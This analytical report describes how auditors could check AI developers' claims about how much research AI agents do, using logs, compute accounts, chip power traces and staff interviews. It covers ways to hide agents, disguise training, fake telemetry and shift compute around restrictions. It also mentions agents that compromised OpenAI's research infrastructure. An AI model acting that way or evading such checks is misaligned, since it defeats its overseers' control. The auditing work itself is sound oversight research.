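The checker can compare Claude's reported share with Anthropic's other code figure, the eightfold rise in code merged per engineer. If Claude wrote exactly 80 percent of the code, people wrote the other 20 percent, which is 1.6 times as much as they used to write. That is hard to believe, because Anthropic says its engineers mostly direct and review. People write less than they used to only if Claude's share is above 87.5 percent. "More than 80 percent" is consistent with a share that high, but the checker should ask for the exact figure and for a sample of the lines counted as human.

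The baseline also needs clarifying, because Anthropic measures the eightfold increase against 2024 in one place and against 2021–2025 in another. Output per engineer had already begun to rise in 2025, so including that year would raise the baseline and make an eightfold increase more impressive.

Some merged code also doesn't advance research. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for a class of errors in the service that customers use. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them, so they probably would not have happened without Claude. The fixes increase Claude's share of code but don't count toward its share of research if the definition excludes work for customers.

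### What Kwa infers from the eightfold figure

Anthropic itself says that eightfold is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa's estimate of the real gain assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. In the simplest economic model, a researcher's output then rises by

8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

where 0.5 is the fraction of time that went to coding.

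In the model, researchers can partly replace other work with code. Kwa varies this assumption and finds that it matters less than one might expect. If code is of little use without matching work on design and analysis, researchers would move time out of coding. If they spent 17 percent of their time on it, they would have to write code about 23 times as fast to account for the eightfold increase in code. The hours they saved would go into other research, and total output would rise about 2.7-fold. If code can replace other work almost completely, they would spend nearly all their time coding, about twice as much as before. They would then need to write code only four times as fast, and total output would rise at most fourfold.

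The estimate is more sensitive to how much the extra lines are worth. In a METR trial in early 2025, ten developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI as on tasks where they couldn't. The table uses Kwa's central estimate from that trial and a figure from Nate Rush of METR, who argued that the real increase could be only about 2.5 times once wordy and nearly worthless code is discounted. The last column replaces Kwa's half, a number Kwa is very unsure of, with 30 percent.

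| Adjustment | Increase in useful code | Output per researcher, half of time on code | Output per researcher, 30% of time on code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| AI code 1.83 times as wordy | 4.4 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Rush's objection | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

Kwa settles on a real gain of about 2.5 times. One reason is that code per person rose from 2.5 times the baseline in late 2025 to 8 times by mid-2026, a period when AI was already writing most of it, so wordiness is unlikely to explain the later growth. This is a fair argument against Rush's first complaint but a weaker one against the second, because people also write more code they barely need when it is easier to produce.

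The checker can measure wordiness directly by having a model take a sample of old human-written changes and recent AI-written ones, and delete every line it can without breaking the tests. If the human code shrinks by 10 percent and the AI code by 45 percent, the AI code was about 1.6 times as wordy. None of these multiples is the speed-up of research as a whole. Kwa converts a multiple of 2.8 into an overall speed-up of about 1.8, using a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that also accounts for computing power.

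### Reconciling the logs with other records

Before using a log, the checker has to find out how much is missing from it. The machines that run the models count tokens for billing, whichever tool the request came from. If they processed 500 billion tokens for research teams in a month and the log contains 440 billion, 12 percent is missing. If the same fraction of AI-led hours is missing and the developer counted those hours as human work, a reported share of 37 percent should be 42 percent.

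The repository provides a second comparison. Each change labelled as an agent's should match a session in the usage log, and each session that ended in a merged change should match a labelled change in the repository. A labelled change with no session points to a gap in the log, and an unlabelled change from a logged session points to a gap in the authorship records.

Both comparisons start from records of AI use, so they can miss a tool that appears in neither set of records. The checker should therefore also start from finished work, such as an improvement in the latest model, an internal results memo or a new evaluation, and ask for every session that contributed to it. If all of *n* randomly chosen pieces of finished work have complete records, the checker can be 95 percent confident that the proportion with missing records is below roughly 3/*n*. This limit is about 5 percent for 60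 pieces and 1 percent for 300.

If a finished project has no AI sessions in the usage logs, the logs may be incomplete, or somebody may have done the work by hand. Checking the code repository is often enough to tell which. For example, an engineer who commits 900 lines of new code ten minutes after starting almost certainly had help.

The checker can also estimate how much two incomplete lists both miss. Suppose an agent that reads staff messages, as in Anthropic's index, finds 400 AI-led tasks, while the logs reveal 600, and 300 appear on both lists. The messages therefore caught half of the tasks in the logs. If they caught half of all AI-led tasks, the total is 800:

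400 × 600 / 300 = 800

The two lists together contain 700 different tasks, and an estimated 100 more are on neither. This estimate assumes that appearing on one list doesn't make a task more likely to appear on the other. But big projects tend to appear on both, so the true number missing is probably higher.

### Grading sessions and finding breaks

Once the log is reasonably complete, the checker draws sessions from it for blind grading under the same written rule that graders apply to the developer's task list. Before grading, the checker groups all the sessions that led to the same change or result, because a task may take a dozen sessions and a grader who sees only the last one might see only a small correction that the agent made on request.

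A simple random sample would also give too little weight to heavy users. At OpenAI in August, a researcher at the 90th percentile used about 12 times as much inference as the median researcher. The checker can group tasks as small, medium or large by human-equivalent hours, sample each group separately, and weight the results by each group's total hours.

The checker next looks for breaks in the record by plotting sessions, tokens and run time by team and day, and asks about every sudden change. Many have good explanations. OpenAI's pause in some of its training in July 2026, for example, should show up as a real fall in activity. Changes of tool are harder to interpret. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had largely replaced ChatGPT for work inside the company. That switch would look like new AI work in a log of Codex alone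 and like a collapse in AI use in a log of ChatGPT alone.

The developer can make later edits to its logs detectable by computing a hash of each day's file and giving the hash to an outsider. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character of the file. It reveals nothing useful about the contents, but it can't show whether the log was complete when the hash was computed.

### Screen time and permission lists

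Logs don't record the work researchers do themselves, but time tracking can. Chan and colleagues propose software in which an AI model sorts what is on a researcher's screen into categories. Some categories cover direct research, such as writing code or designing experiments, and others cover work with AI, such as instructing an agent or reviewing its output. A shift from direct research to work with AI would be strong evidence of automation. Tracking would also measure how much time researchers still spend on code, which Kwa assumes.

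Suppose a developer reports that AI leads 60 percent of its research, but tracking shows that its staff spend most of their day writing code and analysing results themselves. The reported share is then too high, unless agents are completing a lot of work that people barely look at. A reported share of 20 percent is probably too low if staff spend most of the day instructing agents and approving what they return.

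Screen records, like staff messages, miss much of people's thinking and conversation. How staff spend their time can also change because the company's priorities change. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's tally of contributions to safety and alignment, measured in workweeks, rose 77 percent between January and September 2026. OpenAI links the rise to new hires, staff transfers and the aftermath of the Hugging Face incident, all of which could occur without a change in automation.

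Permission lists set out which actions agents may take and how much human approval each needs. Chan and colleagues suggest that these lists cover actions such as changing production code, starting training runs, deploying models and opening sensitive data. The lists are especially useful for testing a claim that nothing runs at AL5. If agents may restart a failed run without asking, the checker can count how often they did so and find out whether anyone looked at the result.

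Written permissions can differ from practice, since managers grant exceptions and people approve requests without reading them. So the checker compares the written permissions with the log. If an agent took an action that needed approval and the log shows none, either the record is incomplete or nobody enforces the rule. A thousand approvals that each took two seconds suggest that the agents were working alone.

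### Privacy and trade secrets

Session logs contain some of a developer's most valuable secrets, including its research ideas and training methods. They also contain whatever staff wrote thinking nobody would read it. Employees may object even more to screen-monitoring software than to log reviews, and if they move sensitive conversations elsewhere, the records become less complete.

Aggregation tools reduce the need for people to read individual sessions. One such tool is Clio, which Anthropic described in 2024. Clio uses a model to summarise each conversation without private details. It then groups similar summaries, uses a model to give each group a title and description, and discards groups that come from too few people. Analysts see the groups and their sizes instead of the conversations. Chan and colleagues suggest that a similar classifier could label a developer's internal agent logs.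 Johnston and colleagues used an automated, privacy-protecting pipeline to compare OpenAI's own staff with outside users. The pipeline could still estimate how long a request would take an experienced person.

Removing names protects staff better than it protects trade secrets. A group titled "filtering synthetic maths problems by disagreement between models" identifies nobody, but a competitor may learn from the title exactly what to try. For publication, a fixed list of categories is safer than model-written titles, and OpenAI's chart of tokens by research phase reveals little about its methods. Auditors who need more detail can run their searches on the developer's machines and take away only the totals.

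Aggregation also makes checking harder, because nobody can trace a total back to a finished project. Discarding small groups can bias the results too. Only a handful of people decide what to train next, so if they consult a model about it, Clio's minimum group size could remove those sessions, and the published figures would omit AI's part in the decisions that matter most. The developer can keep the minimum for public reports and let an auditor on its premises see the small groups.

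## Testing the share against computing power and spending

A usage log shows only the sessions recorded by software that the developer runs. The developer has less control over evidence about computing power. Agents need chips for inference, and other companies hold records related to those chips: the manufacturer's invoices, the cloud provider's bills and the electricity supplier's meter readings. Inside the company, a program called a scheduler assigns jobs to chips and records how long each job ran. Wheatley quotes Anthropic's description of computing power ("compute") as "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

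The total amount of electricity a developer bought is much more reliable than the breakdown of what it was used for. The developer can't change how much it bought, but it can misstate the use, just as it can move a task from "leads" to "collaborates" by editing one field. Most of the checker's work is reconciling the breakdown with the total.

### Two measures

Chan and colleagues propose measuring how much compute goes to each stage of training, to evaluations, to experiments, to internal inference and to serving customers. Internal inference includes running the coding and research agents that staff use. A company that is simply getting bigger should use more inference both internally and for customers, so if internal inference grows faster, AI is probably doing more of the research. The comparison is rough, because customers may take up agents just as quickly as researchers do. Internal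 inference per researcher would be a useful second figure.

Developers already track compute closely to control costs, so the main difficulty is sorting it into categories. Efficiency gains also distort the measure. If a new model does the same work with half the compute, the compute used for internal inference falls by half even though AI does as much of the research as before. The figures are sensitive too, and many leading developers stopped disclosing the compute behind their main training runs in 2024.

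Chan and colleagues' other measure is the capital share of research spending:

capital share = compute spending on research / total research spending × 100

Total research spending includes labour, compute and other costs. As AI takes over work from people, spending should shift from salaries to compute. Companies already track these costs for budgets and taxes. In the invented example below, each of the last three rows changes one thing about year 2 and leaves the agents' work unchanged.

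| | Compute | Labour | Other | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | $600m | $300m | $100m | 60% |
| Year 2 | $1,500m | $350m | $150m | 75% |
| Year 2, chips 40% cheaper | $900m | $350m | $150m | 64% |
| Year 2, salaries doubled | $1,500m | $700m | $150m | 64% |
| Year 2, one more training run | $2,000m | $350m | $150m | 80% |

Either cheaper chips or higher salaries would hide most of the rise from 60 to 75 percent. The checker can correct for both by valuing the second year's chips and staff at the first year's prices and salaries. The share also changes if the developer leaves out other costs. Dividing compute by compute plus labour gives 67 percent for the first year instead of 60.

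Correcting for prices doesn't remove the effect of the extra training run, which is a real purchase unrelated to who does the research, so Chan and colleagues suggest reading the two measures together. Suppose agents used $30 million of inference in year 1, or 3 percent of all research spending. In year 2 they might have used $60 million, still 3 percent, with nearly all the new money going into training, or they might have used $450 million, which is 22.5 percent. The capital share is 75 percent in both cases.

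### How many agents the chips could run

The checker can also calculate the largest number of agents that a developer's chips could support. Suppose a developer has 5,000 chips for internal inference, each chip produces 1,000 tokens a second, and a working agent needs 50 tokens a second. Then

maximum agents = 5,000 × 1,000 / 50 = 100,000

Suppose a developer lists 5,000 chips, each able to run 20 agents, for a total of 100,000 agents. If the usage logs show 120,000 agents at work, either the logs are wrong or the developer has chips it didn't list. If the logs show 40,000, those agents need only 2,000 of the chips, and the developer has to explain what the other 3,000 were doing.

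If the 3,000 unexplained chips were running research agents, the true AI share could be much higher than the reported one. Suppose the developer reports a share of 40 percent, weighted by current hours, so that AI does 40 units of work for every 60 that people do. If the 60,000 missing agents were doing research as productively as the logged ones, AI's work would rise to 100 units and the true share would be 100 of 160, or 62.5 percent. Only 20,000 missing agents, running on 1,000 chips, would bring the share to 50 percent. To rule out a share that high, the checker must account for more than 2,000 of the 3,000 chips.

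The least reliable number in this calculation is the chip speed of 1,000 tokens a second. A chip's speed depends on its type, the size of the model and the number of requests it handles at once. At 400 tokens a second, the chips could run only 40,000 agents and the calculation would show no hidden agents, so a developer hiding some would want to quote a low speed. The checker should measure the speed by running the developer's own model on a few randomly chosen chips.

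Agents also pause while they wait for tests or other programs. If they write 50 tokens a second only half the time, the same chips could serve 200,000 of them. Comparing tokens is therefore safer than comparing agents. In a day, the 5,000 chips could produce 432 billion tokens, and the logged agents would account for about 173 billion. Reading also takes compute, so the speed test should use real sessions, with the long files that agents read.

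### What else the chips may have been doing

Many of the missing chips may have been running models for purposes other than research by agents. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) counts evaluations and reinforcement learning as internal inference, alongside coding agents. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training reinforces whatever scored well. If the task is coding, these attempts can look just like a coding agent's ordinary work.

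| Explanation | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Match the attempts to a training job that used them, and check that the model changed afterwards |
| Evaluations | Multiply questions by attempts by average length, and compare the result with the tokens used |
| Synthetic data (text that a model writes for training another) | Ask for the dataset and count its tokens, including those the team filtered out |
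| Monitoring of other agents | Compare the monitor's workload with the number of actions it checked |
| Idle or broken chips | Compare the claimed idle hours with the power those machines drew |

These tests work because each activity should produce output of a predictable size. If a developer says it used 500 chips to generate synthetic data for 30 days, those chips should have produced about 1.3 trillion tokens. A dataset of 200 billion tokens would account for fewer than 80 of the chips, unless the developer can show that it discarded the rest of the text.

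A developer with many agents will need a lot of inference just to monitor them. IT之家 reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August 2026, in a system that checks actions before agents carry them out. Anthropic also monitors finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look.

Better record-keeping would make the tests quicker. Dean and Larsen propose that companies log the user, chip type and running time of every workload. Entries for inference would also show whether the output feeds into training, and entries for research jobs would name any agent that started them. A checker could use that last field to calculate how much research compute went to jobs that agents launched, a figure that developers don't currently have to keep.

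Some work fits two categories. Suppose a developer trains a model by having it speed up the company's own training code, and engineers then adopt the fastest version. "Reinforcement learning" is an accurate label for this use of the chips, but AI has also done a piece of research. The checker should ask whether anyone used the results of the model's attempts outside that training job.

When there are too many jobs to examine them all, the checker can sample jobs with probability proportional to their compute. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing descriptions of perhaps 30 projects chosen this way from the research that a company classes as not improving capabilities. If a tenth of the compute in a category is mislabelled, a sample of 30 has a 96 percent chance of including at least one mislabelled job. If only 2 percent is mislabelled, the chance falls to 45 percent. Dean and Larsen consider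 their basic method too weak against a company determined to cheat, but they argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6 percent.

### Anthropic's accounts for one week in July

Anthropic has published a partial breakdown of its compute for the week of 13 to 20 July 2026. According to IT之家, about 6 percent of the compute for AI research went to safety research. Within AI-driven research alone, safety received about 12 percent of the compute.

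Anthropic calls its estimate conservative because it doesn't count work that improves both a model's capabilities and its safety as safety research, and it entirely leaves out the compute for safety classifiers, which are models that screen for misuse. It adds that safety research often needs much less compute than training a leading model, so safety research's share of compute understates the effort put into it.

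The rule for counting mixed work can easily affect safety's share more than anything else does. Suppose that out of 100 units of research compute, 6 go to pure safety research, 10 to mixed work and 84 to capabilities. Safety's share is 6 percent under Anthropic's rule, which counts mixed work as capabilities, 11 percent if half of the mixed work counts as safety, and 16 percent if all of it does. Dean and Larsen also count mixed work as capabilities. This makes sense when a company wants to look careful, because it can describe almost any improvement to a model as making it safer.

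EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) instead describes the 12 percent as the share of all research compute used by AI-driven research. That figure would be much more useful to a checker, because it concerns how much of the research AI drives. But IT之家's account is more detailed and probably right.

If it is, the two percentages still limit how much of the compute AI-driven research could have used. Safety work took 12 percent of the compute for AI-driven research and 6 percent of the compute for all research. Safety work within AI-driven research can't exceed total safety work, so AI-driven research used at most about half of Anthropic's research compute that week. If 4 percent of the compute for other research went to safety, AI-driven research used about a quarter.

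That quarter of compute isn't comparable to the 26 percent of graded work that Claude led in August, although the figures would look close. They are shares of different things, and they come from different months in a year when the AI-led share was rising fast. A single week is also a short period for measuring compute. If a new training run had increased total compute by half the following week, safety's share would have fallen from 6 percent to 4 percent with no change in safety research.

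### What happened when OpenAI restricted one model

Restricting only some uses of compute can shift it to other uses, as happened at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, the company had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical capabilities for cyberattacks, and it required staff to run the model in more secure research environments. In the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, while those allocated to other classes rose by 17.2 percent. According to OpenAI, that rise offset about 85 percent of the fall.

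These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the compute. For every 100 chips originally in use, Astra-class work fell from roughly 25 to 10 and everything else rose from 75 to 88. The total fell by about 2 percent, but someone who watched only the Astra figures would have concluded that more than half the activity had stopped.

The figures cover one week and only the reinforcement learning workloads that OpenAI analysed. The starting point was also unusual. OpenAI had tightened its training systems on 20 July after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and from then until 6 August most Astra-class compute went to testing safety and security improvements. Part of the later fall may have happened because those tests ended. Replacing 85 percent of the compute also does not mean keeping 85 percent of the progress, since researchers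 may learn less from an experiment on a weaker model. Still, the pattern agrees with what OpenAI heard from its researchers, who described finding other uses for chips they could no longer use for Astra.

A rule that covers only one category of compute would probably have the same effect. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic discussed limiting the share of compute available to AI research agents. Under that limit, a developer could move chips from agents to bigger training runs. It would comply, and its AI share might really fall, but its models could improve as fast as before. A dishonest developer could instead keep the agents running and report their compute as evaluations.

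*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that a developer can get around almost any limit on what goes into AI research, even one that doesn't mention compute, by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Any such limit therefore needs an account of all the developer's compute. The published categories should add up to a total that the invoices confirm, so that compute removed from one category has to appear in another.

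The rule also needs a default for compute that nobody can classify. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that still works when companies reframe their activities to avoid it. They would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up progress. When an AI share is near a pause threshold, the same approach would count unexplained inference as research by agents until the developer shows otherwise. If the developer wants to impress investors, unexplained inference should not count until the developer shows that agents used it for research, because a higher share would benefit the developer.

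### What outsiders can see

Outsiders can estimate how much compute a developer has without its help, but not what the developer does with it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes estimates of the compute used by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. The compute a company uses can differ greatly from what it owns, because some developers mostly rent from cloud providers, and a count of chip purchases would miss the rented machines. Each estimate combines the compute used for research and for customer inference.

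Large data centres are hard to hide, and Epoch AI's *Epoch Impact Report 2025* describes using satellite and permit data to track their compute, power use and construction. But these estimates go out of date quickly. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If a developer's own compute grows at that rate, an estimate that was right six months ago is now too low by more than a third.

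Governments could find out more. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues list several ways to locate chips: supply-chain tracking, mandatory reporting, intelligence gathering, power monitoring, inspections and whistleblowers. They expect that inspectors will at first need continuing physical access to the chips to learn how they are being used.

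Recent experiments suggest that a chip's power draw reveals what kind of work it is doing. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), researchers measured the power draw of a single NVIDIA H200, a common AI chip, ten million times a second. They recorded 930 five-second traces covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97 percent accuracy on models it had not been trained on. Training was especially easy to recognise from the step in which the chip updates the model.

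The researchers then tried to disguise training as inference in four ways. For three of them, a classifier trained to resist evasion, but not on the disguise being tested, caught at least 99 percent of the training. These results are strong, but they come from one chip with a probe attached. A data centre has tens of thousands of chips, and an inspector would have to get probes installed there.

Software readings from the chips would be cheaper to collect than physical measurements. The dataset in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) includes 93 training workloads, 59 of them disguised as something else, and more than 100 hours of recordings. But the operator controls the software and, according to the H200 study, can fake such readings or replay old ones, which is harder to do with a physical measurement.

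Metering the power of a whole data centre would be the least intrusive option, but it has the weakest evidence. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tests a method for detecting a large training run in the combined power draw of a site where smaller jobs are also running. It uses no real measurements, only data generated from a mathematical model, so the results depend on how closely that model resembles a working data centre.

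Even a perfect detector of this kind would give a checker only part of the answer. It can separate training from inference, but it can't distinguish an agent doing research from a chatbot answering a customer or a model taking an evaluation, because all three are inference. The detector is most useful for testing a developer's claim that certain chips were used for training. If a developer attributes 3,000 chips to training but the chips' power draw looks like inference all month, the claim is false.

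### From chips to a share

To turn compute into an AI share, the checker again needs *q*, the useful human-equivalent hours from each hour of run time. For example, a developer with 2,000 researchers reports that AI does 60 percent of its research, but it has only ten chips for internal agents. At the speeds used above, those chips can run 200 agents. If the agents run around the clock and the researchers work eight-hour days, the agents run for 0.3 hours for every hour a researcher works. A 60 percent share means that AI does 1.5 times as much research as the humans, so *q* would have to be 5. Claude exceeded that when it diagnosed the crashing training jobs, but 5 is hard to believe as an average, so the developer is probably exaggerating.

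The same arithmetic can reveal an understatement. Suppose the developer has 500 chips that demonstrably run research agents, and reports a share of 10 percent. The chips can run 10,000 agents, which supply 15 agent-workdays for every human workday. A share of 10 percent would mean that each hour of agent run time produced less than half a minute of useful work, and few companies would keep paying for so little.

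Most reports will fall between these extremes. With those 500 chips, a share of 60 percent requires six minutes of useful work per hour of run time, and a share of 80 percent requires sixteen. Both are believable, and the checker can't determine which is right from invoices or power readings. Compute measurements, like the logs, also leave out most of what people contribute.

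## Asking the staff

If two researchers decide what to try next without consulting a model, and an agent then writes the code, runs the experiment and drafts the results, only the agent's work will appear in the usage logs and chip schedules. A checker who wants to know who had the idea has to ask the people who were there.

Staff can also tell a checker whether a review was real, which approval records often can't show. They remember how they spent their days before agents arrived. They also know if a manager told them, two weeks before a report was due, to start describing agents' jobs as their own. But staff are much less reliable when asked for a number.

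### How wrong people are about their own speed

Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial that measured the error in people's own estimates of how much AI helped them. The AI models in the trial are long out of date, but in 2026 METR still knew of no other study that had both asked people for such estimates and measured the actual effect in a field experiment.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which 16 programmers completed 246 tasks in large open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read). They had worked on these projects for five years on average. Each programmer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the programmer could use AI on that task.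 Because the programmers had defined the tasks before the flip, nobody could improve the result by splitting work into smaller pieces or writing longer code.

| | Effect of AI on time per task |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Programmers' forecast | 24% less |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured effect | 19% more |

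After finishing, the programmers still misjudged AI's effect on their working time by 39 percentage points. They believed they had worked 1.25 times as fast with AI (1/0.80), but they had worked 0.84 times as fast (1/1.19), so they overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5.

Becker and colleagues attributed the slowdown partly to the setting, where experts worked on code they already knew well, and warned against applying it to later models. The gap between what the programmers believed and what the trial measured is more likely to last, because it came from their inability to tell how long a task would have taken without AI. They could report how long each task actually took, and METR calculated the slowdown from those reports.

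METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. This time the original programmers took 18 percent less time with AI and the new ones 4 percent less, though both margins of error include no effect. By February 2026, METR (2026) thought these figures were unreliable and probably understated the time saved. More programmers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants were holding back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. It had also become hard to record times, because programmers worked on other things while an agent ran.

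METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the method "now unreliable". METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, trials in which everyone gets the same tasks, and trials that assign each person to work entirely with or entirely without AI. The last design would stop people from holding back tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join. Refusals would be a bigger problem for an AI developer, because few engineers at a company where Claude writes most of the code would agree to work by hand, and those who did would probably be the ones who gain least from AI.

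### Value, speed and share

METR has also tried to improve the questions by asking separately how much faster AI made people's work and how much more valuable AI made it. It surveyed 349 technical workers this way between February and April 2026, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students.

METR gives an example of how much the speedup on a week's work can differ from the gain in research. An academic spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Doing the week's work without AI would have taken 0.9 + 30 × 0.1 = 3.9 weeks, so the academic is 3.9 times as fast. But the academic would never have built the website without AI, and it may add very little to the research.

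The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the gain in value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was worded. In one version, respondents estimated how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. In another, they estimated how many months they would have needed without AI to match their last month's work. Respondents retrospectively put the gain in value at 1.3 times in March 2025, and they expected it to reach 2.5 times by March 2027.

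METR warns that these answers may not match reality. It recruited whoever it could reach, and only about 2 percent of the people it emailed replied. Its own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It removed only 3 percent of responses for poor quality, but the remaining answers could be consistent and still wrong.

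These figures describe the productivity of individuals, not the AI share or the speed-up of research as a whole, and a developer's staff can give very different numbers for each. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025. On average they used Claude in 59 percent of their work and reported a 50 percent gain in productivity, yet more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most 20 percent of their work. A developer could have published either 59 percent or a figure of 20 percent or less as its AI share from the same survey. Anthropic notes that some respondents may have taken "fully delegate" to mean no checking at all, and others to allow light checking, which is roughly the difference between AL5 and AL4.

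Anthropic also interviewed 53 of these employees, and the interviews are more useful to a checker than the percentages. People said they delegated work that was boring, easy to verify or low-stakes, and kept design and anything that needed "taste". One said that the more exciting a task was, the less likely they were to use Claude. A checker can test these statements against each project's logs.

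### METR's review of Anthropic's survey

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to support its claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating research. It did so because most of its tests had become too easy to settle the question. On one set of research tasks, the model scored 0.613, just over the 0.6 limit Anthropic had chosen for ruling out the ability of an entry-level researcher.

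Anthropic asked staff whether Claude Opus 4.6, after three months of improvements to the software and tools around it, had a better than even chance of replacing an entry-level researcher outright. It reported that "none of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold" and rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as "very low".

The answer options were too coarse to support that rating. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 1 percent had to choose the same answer as one who put it at 49 percent. METR suggests adding an option for chances below 1 percent, or letting people write any number.

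Sixteen people is also a small sample. Even if Anthropic had drawn them at random and none had thought the model could do the job, up to about 17 percent of the technical staff might have thought so, and that group might include the people who had used the model most. METR asks for a larger sample and a description of what access each person had to the model and for how long.

The survey's wording may have biased the answers. Its title and opening told staff that it would help decide whether "ASL-4", a stricter level of safeguards, applied. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considers it reasonable to tell people what a survey is for, but thinks this framing could have led staff to understate what the model could do.

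Five of the 16 at first gave an answer other than the lowest one. Anthropic contacted them individually and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but it received only summaries of these conversations. METR also points out that one of the five never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted this as a no.

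Following up only on the inconvenient answers is a mistake even when everyone is honest. Some of the eleven who gave the lowest answer may also have misunderstood the threshold, in the opposite direction, but nobody followed up with them. A checker should question equal proportions of both groups or, in a sample this small, everyone.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence from outside the report. The model had been on sale for months without any credible report of it automating a field of research, and METR had tested it independently. METR updated its review expecting Anthropic to correct the count and clarify that the survey had assumed only "modest" improvements to the software around the model.

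Anthropic's next published poll was larger. In March 2026 it asked 130 members of its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, a newer model, compared with having no AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The question covered only the kinds of projects people would have done anyway, which avoids the problem of the website. But people still had to imagine working without AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was "somewhat lower" and cites METR's finding that programmers overestimate it. If the staff overstated their output by a factor of 1.5, as the programmers in the 2025 trial did, the true figure would be about 2.7 times, though nobody knows whether the same error applies to different people and better tools.

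In its August 2026 risk report, the company rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before, according to Webull.

### How to conduct the interviews

Interviews let a checker ask what a survey answer meant, and METR used them at Anthropic in autumn 2026. The checker should choose the interviewees, because a developer will offer people who speak well and agree with its figure. The developer supplies a complete staff list, including contractors, and the checker draws names at random from each team. If 5 percent of the staff know about an instruction to relabel work, 60 random interviews have a 95 percent chance of reaching at least one of them. The few people who prepare the figure are the most likely to know, so the checker also interviews all of them.

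Before each interview, the checker picks two or three pieces of work that the person finished in the past month, such as a merged change or an experiment. The interviewee explains how each was done, from the first idea to the decision to use the result. The checker doesn't ask what percentage of the work AI did or which automation level it belongs to. Anthropic's employees agreed on the level only about a third of the time, whereas a trained grader can apply one rule to everyone's account of what happened.

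The checker has already read the logs for these projects but doesn't show them until the interviewee has finished. Suppose a researcher says, "I decided to filter the data by length." The log shows that an agent proposed six filters, recommended length, and got the reply "ok". The researcher may be telling the truth, having thought of length weeks earlier, so the checker asks why the other five were worse. A good answer is evidence of human judgement that the log didn't record. If the researcher can't remember the other five, the agent probably made the choice.

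Asking staff can also show whether they really reviewed the AI's work, because someone who can describe a flaw in detail has read it. One of Anthropic's security engineers, for example, described a proposal by Claude as "really smart in the dangerous way", the sort of idea a talented junior engineer might have.

| Question | What to compare the answer with |
|---|---|
| Where did the idea for this experiment come from, and what did you reject? | The opening messages of the agent's session |
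| What did you ask the agent for, and when did you next give it an instruction? | Interventions and run time in the usage log |
| What did you look for when you reviewed this change? | Review comments and the time before approval |
| What did you do by hand a year ago that you no longer do? | The frozen task basket |
| What did you do the last time the agents were unavailable? | Code and experiments from that day |
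| Has anyone told you how to describe or label AI's work, and when? | Dates of changes to the grading rules |
| Who knows more about this than you do? | The list of people still to interview |

A checker can ask staff what they did during an outage of their AI agents, instead of asking them to imagine working without agents. If a team merged almost no code that day and spent it in meetings, that suggests it depends heavily on agents. A short outage exaggerates the dependence, though, because people can put work off until the agents are back.

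Managers and company lawyers should not attend staff interviews. A manager often knows less than the engineer about how a particular change was made, and may have approved the labels the checker is testing. The checker can interview managers separately and note where their accounts differ from those of their teams. METR recommends surveying managers about the value AI adds, because they see many people's output and decide how much to spend on tools.

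People who have recently left the company no longer depend on it for a salary, and they remember the old grading rules and haven't gotten used to the new ones. But they may hold a grudge or misremember details, and they usually can't look anything up. A former employee who says "we changed the definition in June" gives the checker a date to check in the records. People who left more than about a year ago will mostly describe a way of working that no longer exists.

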